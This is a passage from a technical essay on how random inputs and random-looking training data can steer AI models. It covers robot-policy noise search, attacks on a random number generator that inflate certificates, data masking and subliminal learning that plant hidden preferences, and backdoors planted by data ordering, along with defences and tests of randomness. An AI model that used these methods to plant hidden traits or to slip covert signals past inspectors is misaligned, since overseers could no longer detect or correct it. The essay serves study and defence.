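bits of choice. For the parcel, "left" costs 0.74 bits, "right" 1.36 and "return" 6.64. No cleverer scheme is cheaper. However the sender chooses the bits, if the action always follows, then the relative entropy between the sender's bits and fair ones is at least log₂(1/p). This follows from the data-processing inequality, which also holds for relative entropy: the chosen bits must differ from fair bits at least as much as a certain action differs from one with probability p.

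The steering capacity does not depend on the tokens' probabilities. A sender who can set u freely can produce any of the three tokens, so the capacity is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, even though one of the tokens normally appears once in a hundred times. The probabilities matter when the sender's choice is restricted. For instance, a sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 10 percent, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, or 66 bits of surprisal. A sender who sets the random number for every token can still dictate this sentence, but one who can only choose a 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion options, and almost certainly none of them produces it.

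A sender may also be limited to drawing noise honestly and picking the best of N draws. At least one draw leads to the action with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If an action has probability p = 0.01 on each draw, the chance that at least one draw produces it is 63 percent with 100 draws and 95 percent with 300. Choosing one of N draws takes log₂ N bits, so the sender needs roughly 1/p draws, or log₂(1/p) bits of choice. Each additional bit doubles the number of draws, and an action that requires 20 bits needs about a million. The sender must also be able to predict or test the result of each draw before committing to one.

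### Searching for the right noise

Gradient-based search can find noise that random draws almost never produce. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-dimensional example in which a policy had learned only to reach for the nearest object, and the task was to make it reach for one farther away. Picking the best of 1,024 random draws worked in 3 percent of cases. If every case were equally hard, the chance of a suitable draw would be about 1 in 34,000, which is equivalent to 15 bits of selection. A search that adjusted the noise step by step succeeded in 89.7 percent of cases after 1,000 runs of the sampler. It did far better with about the same number of runs because it used information about how small changes in the noise alter the action.

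Such a search is slower and less successful on a full-sized robot model. On 62 difficult simulated tasks, 100 steps of optimisation raised the success rate from 4.6 to 15.6 percent. Each decision took 9.8 seconds instead of 0.15, and the search had to start again for every decision. The model turned most noise into a few familiar movements, and changing the noise by one unit moved the action by only about 0.001 per dimension. Gökmen and colleagues reached 19.9 percent, at half a second per decision, by pushing the model towards the target at every denoising step. But this requires access to the model's internal computation, which a sender who controls only the noise doesn't have.

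In one scene, the robot reached for the wrong object with all 32 random seeds tried. The noise might still be able to make it pick up the right one, since an action with a probability of 5 percent would fail to appear in 32 draws about one time in five. The pushing method did make the robot pick up the right object in 26 of 32 attempts. According to a proof by Gökmen and colleagues, that method cannot produce an action to which the policy gives zero probability, so the correct movement must already have been possible.

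Some models have more than one noise input, and securing only the obvious one may leave a more effective channel open. World-action models predict a video of what will happen along with the robot's movements, and draw separate noise for each. *LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) found that in three such models, the movements were more sensitive to the video noise than to the action noise. Choosing the video noise with its own method raised the average success rate by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for applying Wagenmaker's method to the action noise.

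The video noise in one of these models has 506,880 entries, too many for an actor to set one by one, so Liu and colleagues fixed a small number r of random noise patterns and trained the actor to mix them. If a fraction p of all noise vectors would improve the robot's behaviour in a given situation, the chance that no mixture does so is at most (1 − p)ʳ, because the possible mixtures include r independent random draws. With 32 patterns and p = 0.05, this bound is 19 percent. The actor can also use other mixtures, so it may succeed even when all 32 draws fail.

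### Actions that noise cannot produce

Control over a model's noise is weaker than control over its weights, because no number of draws will produce an action that has probability zero. Software for language models often discards all but the likeliest tokens before sampling, and then no value of u selects the others. Robot policies have a similar limit. Wagenmaker and colleagues warned that a policy trained on a very narrow set of demonstrations may offer too few options, and that nobody can yet tell in advance how far a given policy can be steered. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) reported in *OGPO* that methods such as noise steering learn quickly if the original policy already covers good actions but struggle to find new behaviour. Their own method, which retrains the whole policy, did much better.

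The limit is less strict for Gaussian noise, because a sender can submit vectors that the model would almost never draw at random. The model has not learned to handle such vectors and may behave unreliably. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore restricted each entry of the noise to a fixed range, with a bound that was usually somewhere from ±1 to ±3 when the robot was learning by practice.

The vector's length also matters. A Gaussian vector with n entries nearly always has a length close to √n, with a typical relative variation of 1/√(2n), or 0.1 percent for 506,880 entries. Liu and colleagues multiplied the noise by various factors and found that one model, Cosmos3-Edge, failed if the factor was below 0.95 or above 1.05. Another, DreamZero-14B, worked normally between 0.1 and 1.2 but failed at 1.5.

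A saboteur could therefore disable Cosmos3-Edge by making its noise slightly more than 5 percent too large, without knowing anything about the task. This is much easier than steering it towards a chosen action, but also easy to notice. An error of 5 percent is about 50 times the normal variation, so a program that measured the length of each vector would detect it at once, though the program would miss a golden ticket of normal length.

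### Tampering with the generator

A sender who can't choose individual random numbers may still be able to alter the program that generates them. The US National Security Agency did this in cryptography by promoting a generator with a hidden weakness, Dual_EC_DRBG, which became an official standard and the default in a widely used security library.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier's answer by checking it on many noisy copies of the input. They modified PCG64, the default generator in the numerical library NumPy. NumPy turns each 64-bit number from PCG64 into a Gaussian value, using 8 bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, 1 for the sign and 55 for the position within the slice. Their most effective attack set the sign bit so that the noise was always positive. The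 noise then only made pixels brighter, and the classifier's answers looked more stable than they were.

Dahiya and colleagues tested the attack on 500 small photographs. They measured the certified radius, which is the distance within which the answer supposedly cannot change. Among photographs that received the same label with and without the attack, the radius more than doubled for 18 percent. The largest increase, by a factor of 81, is less alarming than it sounds because their settings capped the radius at 0.80. The radius without the attack was therefore at most 0.01, and the attack turned an almost worthless guarantee into a respectable one. The radius shrank for about a quarter of the images, so the sender can bias the certificates as a group but has little control over any particular one.

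A milder version flipped the sign less often. It more than doubled the radius for 5 percent of images, and the largest increase was 18-fold. The standard tests for random generators, published by the US standards agency NIST, could detect it only in sequences longer than about 100,000 bits, although NIST's recommended minimum for the relevant tests is 100 bits. Another attack concentrated the noise near zero and overstated one radius sixfold, but its noise passed a leading test of whether 5,000 values follow a bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the final noise as well as the raw bits, with larger samples and several tests.

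### Mixing in trusted random bits

A designer can avoid having to detect tampering by mixing the supplied bits with random bits from a trusted source. Let X be the k bits that the sender supplies and R an equal number of trusted bits. The system uses neither directly, but combines them with XOR to get Z = X ⊕ R. As before, S is everything else the system receives and A is its action. If R is uniformly random and independent of X and S, then for any values x, s and z

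P(Z = z | X = x, S = s) = P(R = z ⊕ x | X = x, S = s) = 2⁻ᵏ

Z therefore has the same distribution whatever the sender supplies, so I(X;Z|S) = 0. Given S, the supplied bits can affect the action only through Z, and the data-processing inequality gives

I(X;A|S) ≤ I(X;Z|S) = 0

This holds for every way of choosing X, so the steering capacity is zero. In the parcel example, "return" comes up 1 percent of the time whatever the sender does. The same step would defeat the attack on the sign bit.

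The proof depends on several assumptions:

- **The sender must choose X without knowing R.** A sender who sees the trusted bits first can supply R ⊕ z and obtain any z, just as a sender with both lines of static could control the sorting robot. The system should therefore fix the supplied bits before it draws its own.
- **The trusted bits must be fair.** If each is 0 nine times in ten, XOR turns the channel into the wire that flips one bit in ten, and each supplied bit can still carry 0.531 bits.
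- **The supplied bits must have no other route to the action.** The code that later turns Z into Gaussian noise must also be sound, since an attacker could tamper with the noise there instead.
- **The sender must get only one attempt.** A sender who can restart the system until they like the result is back to picking the best of N draws, and 300 restarts give a 95 percent chance of "return".

In practice, the trusted bits usually come from a generator that expands a short secret seed. The capacity is then not exactly zero, because the seed has fewer possible values than R. But if the generator is cryptographically secure, no sender with realistic computing power can exploit the difference.

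If the designer has a trusted source R, using it alone is simpler than mixing it with X. Mixing is useful when the designer isn't sure which source to trust. The proof also works with R and X exchanged, so Z is uniformly random if either source is fair and independent of the other. Dahiya and colleagues note that cryptographic generators commonly combine sources this way, so that an attacker has to defeat both.

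They also explain why machine-learning systems rarely do so. XOR itself takes almost no computation, but a cautious application that maintains its own pool of randomness may spend several thousand instructions on each value it draws, and certifying one small colour photograph with 10,000 noisy copies takes about 31 million values. Engineers also like to repeat a run exactly by reusing its seed, and after mixing they can do this only if they have stored the trusted bits or the seed that produced them. Mixing also blocks legitimate senders. An operator who depends on a golden ticket can't use mixing, because it would turn the ticket into ordinary noise.

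## Steering a model through random-looking training data

Choosing a model's training data can change which outputs it produces, even if the data are random numbers, whereas choosing its noise at run time only selects among outputs it can already produce. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained language models to continue lists of random numbers, which changed which animal the models named as their favourite. They chose which numbers the training would skip, but not the numbers themselves.

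### Skipping some of the numbers

A language model learns from a text by predicting each token in turn. The loss measures how bad the predictions were, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A trainer can mask a token by leaving it out of the loss, so that the model still reads the token but does not learn to predict it.

Long and Paulo took 19,990 prompts that asked for more numbers in a list and filled in the replies with uniform random integers from 0 to 999. They then did the following:

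1. They trained a copy of the model on all the numbers.
2. They used this copy to estimate how far training on each number would push the model towards naming a target animal, such as the elephant, and away from 16 others.
3. They ranked the numbers by this estimate and masked a share of them from one end of the ranking.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest and asked it 200 times for its favourite animal.

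Before any training, Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, named the elephant 17 percent of the time. Training it with the most "anti-elephant" 27 percent of the numbers masked raised that rate to 80 percent, averaged over five runs. Masking numbers at random left the rate at 18 to 21 percent, and masking the most "pro-elephant" numbers lowered it to nearly zero.

The same procedure raised the rate at which the model chose "cat" from 2 to 54 percent, "lion" from 13 to 47 and "wolf" from 4 to 45. "Snake", "dragon" and "orangutan", which the model had rarely chosen, reached only 6 to 8 percent, and "polar bear" barely changed. But a low final rate can still reflect a large change. The odds of "cat" rose roughly 60-fold, compared with 20-fold for "elephant", because "cat" started much lower.

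Long and Paulo call their work a preliminary research note. They expect the results to hold up but are unsure why the method works. It works best on models that store a number of several digits as a single token. The most effective numbers differ from model to model, even between models built by the same recipe with different random seeds and data orders, so a sender needs the ranking for the particular model.

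### Why leaving numbers out has an effect

Training on number i moves the weights a small distance η (the learning rate) in the direction sᵢ that makes the number more probable. Let q be the gradient of the model's preference for elephants, meaning the direction in which a small change of weights raises that preference fastest. To a first approximation, training on the whole list changes the preference by

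η Σ mᵢ aᵢ, where aᵢ = q · sᵢ

and mᵢ is 0 for a masked number and 1 for any other. Each aᵢ is a small push towards elephants or away from them. The number 713 has no connection with elephants, but the same weights help to produce both words and numbers, so a change that favours 713 usually alters the odds of "elephant" a little too.

With random data, these pushes cancel. Suppose the model has learned to give each possible number x its true probability p(x). The average direction of movement is then

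Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Individual numbers still push, but only chance differences between them remain in the total.

Masking stops the pushes from cancelling out. If the pushes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, dropping the lowest 27 percent leaves an average push of 0.45σ. With ten numbers per reply, there would be about 200,000 numbers in all. The chosen mask would leave a total push of about 66,000σ towards the elephant, while a random mask of the same size would leave around 380σ in one direction or the other. This roughly 170-fold gap arises in the same way as the gap between random and matched signs in a network's inputs.

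The approximation also predicts that the total push is greatest when the mask removes only the half of the numbers that push the wrong way. Masking more than half discards numbers that help.

| Share masked | "Elephant" rate | Predicted total push (σ times the count of all numbers) | Predicted average push per remaining number (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
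| 27% | 80% | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 92% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.18 | 1.75 |

The measured rate does peak at 50 percent, but the rates at 10 and 90 percent are far apart even though the total push is the same for both. One possible reason is that training software commonly averages the loss over the remaining tokens, so fewer tokens do not mean smaller steps. The average push per number would then matter as well as the total.

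Another test supports the idea that the effect comes from many small pushes. Long and Paulo masked one tenth of the ranking at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1 percent when they masked the most pro-elephant tenth to 50 percent when they masked the most anti-elephant tenth. If a handful of special numbers had caused the effect, the rate would have jumped at the ends of the ranking and stayed flat in between.

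The approximation is limited because the directions sᵢ and q change as the weights change. When Long and Paulo computed the ranking on the untrained model instead of the trained copy, masking anti-elephant numbers raised the rate to only 25–28 percent. Masking pro-elephant numbers still lowered it, to 12 percent with a tenth of the numbers masked and to 3 percent with 27 percent masked. The simple sum does not explain why the untrained model's ranking worked so much better for lowering the rate than for raising it.

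### The selection is the message

The random numbers contain nothing about elephants, since a Python program drew them without reference to any animal. A model that treats them as noise is right about them. Everything the sender contributes is in the choice of which numbers to mask. If the sender masks 27 percent of them, that choice can carry at most

0.27 log₂(1/0.27) + 0.73 log₂(1/0.73) = 0.84 bits

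per number, or about 168,000 bits over 200,000 numbers. The sender's purpose needs far less. Picking one of 17 animals and whether to promote or suppress it takes about 5 bits. The other bits go into matching the mask to the random numbers that happened to come up.

Masking requires control over the training code. A sender who only supplies data could instead generate many lists and discard the unhelpful ones, but the effect is weaker. The pushes within a list of ten partly cancel before the sender can choose, so if they are independent, selecting whole lists makes the total push smaller by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

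### Subliminal learning

Long and Paulo were following up a 2025 discovery that Alex Cloud and others called subliminal learning. Cloud's team gave a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls" and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, yet it began to name the owl as its favourite animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with somewhat larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes.

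Here the teacher's instruction does the work of the mask, by making some numbers slightly more likely than others. Suppose the instruction acts like a small change δ in the weights. The teacher's probability for a number x is then about p(x)(1 + δ · s(x)), where p(x) is the student's probability and s(x) is the direction in which training on x moves the student. Averaged over the teacher's numbers, the student's movement along δ is

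Σ p(x)(1 + δ · s(x)) δ · s(x) = Σ p(x)(δ · s(x))²

because the first part again averages to zero. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so a small enough training step never moves the student away from the teacher along δ, and normally moves it closer. The sum is also proportional to the relative entropy between the teacher's numbers and the student's. If the two distributions were identical, the student would learn nothing about owls.

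The argument applies only if the teacher and student have the same starting weights, since otherwise δ describes a change that has no counterpart in the student. Cloud and others did find that transfer through numbers depended on a shared base model, although later work has found weak transfer between different ones. The argument also shows only that the student will move somewhat along δ, and this movement may be too small, or of the wrong kind, to change its favourite animal.

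One can strengthen the signal by choosing among the teacher's replies. Shah, Chooi and colleagues, in *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, scored each reply by the average, over its tokens, of

log P(token | with the instruction) − log P(token | without it)

which is the evidence per token that the teacher had received the instruction. Students trained on the 10,000 highest-scoring replies picked up the preference more strongly than students trained on a random 10,000, and the lowest-scoring replies had a negligible effect for most animals. The selection worked even for elephants and dogs, which had failed to transfer before. It did not help numbers from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to influence one with 3 billion.

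A sender can also steer a model without using text written by a teacher. *Logit-linear selection*, which Ishaq Aden-Ali and others introduced in 2026, uses a similar score to pick examples from an existing set of human or machine preferences between answers. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the chosen pairs look unrelated to the target instruction, but training on them produces the behaviour the instruction describes, even in different models. However, these pairs are ordinary text, which can hint at its author's preferences in more ways than a list of numbers can.

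### Where in the data the signal is

An early explanation for subliminal learning was token entanglement. Amir Zur and others found that making a model more likely to output "owl" also makes it more likely to output certain numbers, such as 087. A teacher model that favours owls would then produce 087 more often, and a student model that learned to produce 087 would come to favour owls.

Simon Schrodi and others (2025) tested this by removing the entangled numbers from the training data. The preference still transferred, so entanglement between particular pairs of tokens cannot fully explain it. They found the signal in divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would produce different tokens. When each teacher always picks its most probable token, the datasets are nearly identical except at these positions. Masking them removed most of the effect.

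That result is partly a matter of logic, because a token that every teacher would write after the same text carries no new information about which teacher wrote it. The token might push the student towards some animal, but the push would be the same whichever teacher wrote it. Long and Paulo's uniform numbers did not come from a teacher, so they contain no divergence tokens, which is why their effect can be spread over the whole ranking.

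Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, asked whether a defender could find the responsible tokens from their gradients. Paulo was a co-author, and the later masking experiment turned the same idea from a filter into a means of control. The best of the three gradient methods, EK-FAC, scores a piece of training data z by

∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(target answer)

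where L is the loss and H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Apart from this correction, the score is the product of gradients from the derivation above.

In one Qwen model with a preference for dogs, the top-scoring 10 percent of tokens had the same effect as the whole dataset but included only about a fifth of the divergence tokens. Further tests showed that EK-FAC succeeded mostly by finding divergence tokens, so a small share of them may produce most of the effect. In another model, OLMo, EK-FAC found a different signal.

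As a defence, the method was unreliable. It worked less well for elephants than for dogs in the same Qwen model, and Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for such differences. Removing whole replies worked less well than masking tokens, which is expected if the signal sits in a few tokens scattered over many replies. Divergence tokens were usually the better guide, but finding them requires comparing teachers with different preferences. Both approaches also require the defender to suspect a particular hidden preference, such as one for dogs, because otherwise there is no target gradient to compute.

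### What changes inside the student

Finding the tokens that carry a preference does not explain what the student learns from them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed that it learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that one can add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They computed the teacher's vector as

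v = average of [activation with "You love cats" − activation with a neutral instruction]

over many prompts, and the student's vector as the average change in its activations during training. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed little such alignment.

Blank and colleagues then intervened on each vector. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, with the instruction still in place, eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. Adding the vector to a teacher without the instruction made its numbers transfer the preference. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed over half of its new behaviour. These interventions are stronger evidence than the similarity between the vectors, which could have been a side effect of training. The explanation is still incomplete,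 because part of the student's preference remained, and Blank and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

If the explanation is right, a preference should transfer when adding its vector to the original model produces that preference. Token entanglement does not predict this. The prediction held fairly well across 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector had no effect on the model's answers, and neither did training on the numbers. The peacock at first seemed to be an exception, because its vector worked but the preference did not transfer after two passes through the data, though it did after ten.

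Students even learned vectors that Blank and colleagues chose at random. The students' activations shifted in the teacher's direction, but they acquired no recognisable trait. To produce a particular trait through numbers, a sender therefore needs a vector that already has the intended meaning inside the model.

Divergence tokens and steering vectors are compatible explanations, since the first concerns which data matter and the second concerns what the student learns from them. Masking tokens can test only the first explanation and removing a vector only the second. Neither experiment establishes which kinds of training produce the effect.

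### Whether it depends on the method of training

Most of these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to train an existing model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. When the rank r is low, the correction can act in only a few directions, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight freely.

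Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, weaker at low and high ranks, and absent with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning. They also reported that transfer required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. They argued that without rescaling, a few weights with very large gradients outweigh the small, consistent push along the teacher's vector.

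*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that neither condition is necessary. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need a larger one. With the rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 percent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time. With 500,000 lists, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Plain gradient descent without Adam also worked with 100,000 different lists, but failed with the same number of training steps on 10,000 lists repeated 30 times.

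One successful case refutes a claim of necessity even if an attempt with 10,000 lists failed, because that failure shows only that those lists were not enough. However, Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, excluding rates that made its answers incoherent. Their figures therefore show what a sender might achieve under favourable settings, and do not measure how often ordinary training would produce the effect.

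They explain the pattern by regularisation, meaning any restriction that favours simple solutions over complicated ones. A student can fit a few thousand lists by memorising them, but each new list makes memorising harder. Learning the teacher's preference is a simpler way to fit them all. Low ranks and penalties on large weights restrict the student in a similar way. With 10,000 lists, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference, but adding a penalty made its preference about as strong as that of an unpenalised rank-8 student.

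Adding up small pushes gives another reason why different lists matter more than repeated ones. The teacher's consistent push grows in proportion to the number of lists, while the combined accidental pushes of individual lists grow with its square root. Repeating a list also repeats its accidental push, so the ratio does not improve. This doesn't explain why low ranks need so much less data, which the idea of simple solutions explains better. Under either explanation, a practice that engineers might adopt to keep a model close to its original behaviour can strengthen a hidden preference.

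Another finding by Nief and colleagues does not depend on the dispute over ranks. A student may show the preference only when its instructions resemble those it had in training. They trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher with a standard opening instruction that named the model as Qwen, with one that named it as ChatGPT, or with none, and then tested each student with all three. At rank 32, the students named the wolf this often:

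| Instruction in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

An inspector who tested the second student under the name Qwen would conclude that it disliked wolves. The result also depends on the wording of the test. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal when asked for a one-word answer, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

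### Topics and preferences

A student may pick up the subject of its teacher's attitude without picking up whether that attitude is positive or negative. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers told to love cats with teachers told to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42 percent of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original model. A sender who tried to put a model off cats this way would therefore have made it more likely to name a cat as the animal it loved.

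This depended on the trait. With the colour crimson, students of the teacher that loved it named it as their favourite in 65 percent of answers, against 3 percent for students of the teacher that hated it. Most experiments had used only teachers that loved something, so they could not show whether the students had picked up the preference or just the topic.

The influence also reached images, although the students had trained only on numbers. Amjith and colleagues used a model that processes text and images and also interprets prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image. When they replaced the generator's prompt interpreter with a student of a cat-loving teacher, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. For other animals, the increases were between 4 and 10 points. Colours and art styles hardly appeared more often, even though the students' internal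 representations had shifted towards them.

Adding one constant vector to every token of the original model raised the share of cat images by 7.2 percentage points. This supports the steering-vector explanation in a setting it was not designed for. The explanation also helps explain the failures with colour. The choice of animal depends on the whole prompt, so a small shift to every token can change it, but the colour of a dress depends mostly on the single token "dress".

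Amjith and colleagues also found a way to look for hidden traits without the training data. They translated the LoRA correction to the student's weights into the words it made more likely, and this identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that never showed up in the images. The defender does not have to guess the target first, as the gradient methods require, but does need access to the weights. The traits were also simple ones, such as an animal or a colour.

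### The order of the examples

A sender who cannot choose the training data may still be able to choose their order. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and others showed that an attacker could disrupt training by reordering the data, without changing any example or label. The attacker could slow or stop learning. The attacker could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for behaviour of the attacker's choice, by grouping ordinary examples so that their combined gradient resembled that of malicious ones.

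Order offers a great many choices. The 19,990 lists in Long and Paulo's data have 19,990! possible orders, which amounts to about 257,000 bits, more than the mask allows. But each bit has less effect. Let g₁ and g₂ be the loss gradients of two examples at the starting weights θ, and let H₁ and H₂ be the matrices that describe how those gradients change with the weights. Training on example 1 and then on example 2 leads to approximately

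θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η² H₂g₁

and the reverse order leads to

θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η² H₁g₂

Reordering the examples leaves the terms in the learning rate η unchanged, so order matters only through the much smaller terms in η². Masking an example changes the term in η. Order can also affect the terms in η if the learning rate falls during training, because early examples then count for more. The same is true if training stops before the model has seen every example, because the order then determines which examples it sees.

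More recent experiments suggest that the order of training examples has a modest effect on subliminal learning when it isn't chosen deliberately. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers mattered much more than the training seed, which normally determines the order. But we can learn little about the worst order by testing random ones, just as we can learn little about the worst change to an image by randomly raising or lowering its pixel values.

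If a sender controls only the order of the examples, the trainer can block the steering by shuffling them with trusted random numbers after receiving them. Shuffling does not protect against a sender who selected the examples, because the examples' effects on the model add up to nearly the same total in any order.

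## Whether an AI can tell a message from noise

Mixing and shuffling protect an AI whether or not a sender exists. The AI or an inspector could also examine a random-looking input and ignore it if it contains a message. This would require a test that distinguishes messages from randomness, and such tests vary greatly in power.

### Statistical tests

A statistical test of randomness computes a number from a sequence and rejects the sequence if real randomness would rarely produce a number that extreme. The simplest is the frequency test, which counts the 1s in a binary sequence. Ten thousand fair coin tosses give between 4,850 and 5,150 heads about 99.7 percent of the time, so a tester might reject any 10,000-bit sequence whose count of 1s is outside that range.

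A sequence can pass this test and still be completely predictable. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = (a xₜ + c) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 0, it produces

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then repeats. Each number from 0 to 15 appears once per cycle, so in binary the cycle has exactly as many 0s as 1s. But even and odd numbers alternate, and anyone who knows the rule can compute the whole sequence from a single number.

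Testers look for such patterns with batteries of tests. Two well-known ones are NIST's SP 800-22 and BigCrush, part of the software library TestU01. Generators with a larger state can pass these. Tao, Doshi and colleagues note in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) that a linear congruential generator with an 88-bit state passes BigCrush. Tao and Barkeshli write in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) that permuted congruential generators, which scramble each number before releasing it, need a state of at most 49 bits to pass it.

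In 2020 Bouillaguet and others showed how to recover the 128-bit state of NumPy's default generator, a permuted one, from 64 outputs with at most 20,000 hours of processor time. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) explains that 624 outputs of the Mersenne Twister, another common generator, are enough to predict the rest without the seed. Secure and insecure generators can pass the same NIST tests, as *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) points out, so passing them is weak evidence that nobody can predict the sequence.

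### Compression as the ideal test

A stricter test would reject any sequence with a pattern, which can be defined as anything that allows a shorter description of the sequence. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and stops. A program of a few dozen characters can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but most million-bit strings can't be printed by any program much shorter than the string itself.

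If X is a uniformly random string of n bits, the chance that a program can save c bits or more is

P(K(X) ≤ n − c) ≤ 2⁻ᶜ

The proof only requires counting. If no valid program is the beginning of another, at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs have n − c bits or fewer. Each prints at most one string, and there are 2ⁿ strings of length n. Coin tosses would therefore have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a line of static that can be compressed by at least 20 bits.

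Per Martin-Löf extended the idea to infinite sequences in 1966. No sequence can pass every conceivable test, because for any sequence there is a test that rejects only that sequence. Martin-Löf therefore required a random sequence to pass only the tests that a computer program can carry out. This is equivalent to requiring that, for some constant c, the first n bits have a complexity of at least n − c for every n. The binary digits of π look irregular but fail, because a short program can compute any number of them.

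No program can carry out the ideal test, because no program can compute K. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with K above a billion bits. But the second program would consist of little more than the first program and the number "a billion", so it would be a description of that string shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's having K above a billion.

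A tester can show that a string has a pattern by finding a short program that prints it, but can almost never prove that a string has no pattern. Gregory Chaitin proved that any given system of mathematical proof has a limit L, such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints it) above L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts this limit at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases. An AI that finds no pattern in a long line of static therefore cannot prove that there is none.

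### Tests that a computer can carry out

Cryptographers ask for less. They require a sequence to pass every test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a seed s of k bits into n bits, and for every such test D the difference

|P(D accepts G(s)) − P(D accepts n fair coin tosses)|

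must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power as the seed gets longer. The ideal test would reject ten million bits from a 256-bit seed at once, because the seed and a short program describe them all. But finding that seed by trial and error could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷.

Such generators exist if one-way functions do, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Cryptographers assume that they exist, without a proof.

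In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that distinguishing a generator's output from randomness is equivalent to predicting its next bit. One direction is simple: if someone can guess the next bit more than half the time, then counting correct guesses is a successful test. For the other direction, suppose a test accepts the generator's output more often than it accepts coin tosses, by a margin of ε. Start with n coin tosses and replace them with the generator's bits one at a time, from the left. The test's acceptance rate rises by ε over n replacements, so at some position one replacement raises it by at least ε/n. To predict the bit there, a predictor takes the generator's earlier bits, guesses the next one, fills in the rest with coin tosses and runs the test. It keeps the guess if the test accepts and reverses it otherwise, and is right with a probability of at least

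½ + ε/n

A test with a margin of 0.1 on 1,000 bits gives a predictor that is right at least 50.01 percent of the time at some position. A secure generator rules out even this tiny advantage. The equivalence also means that a language model, which learns by predicting the next token, is a randomness test for the data it trains on.

A pseudorandom generator can also hide a message. The sender XORs the message with the generator's output, and a receiver who has the seed reverses this. The result looks as random as the generator's output to anyone without the seed. If a test could tell the encrypted message from coin tosses, a tester could XOR the same message into any string and apply the test to tell the generator's output from coin tosses.

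### Noise relative to the observer

Shannon's entropy does not describe what such an observer experiences. A million bits from a 256-bit seed have an entropy of at most 256 bits, yet to an observer without the seed every one of them is a surprise. Finzi and colleagues defined two quantities that depend on how much computing time T the observer has. Among all programs P that can compute probabilities and generate samples within that time, one looks for the program that minimises

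|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable.

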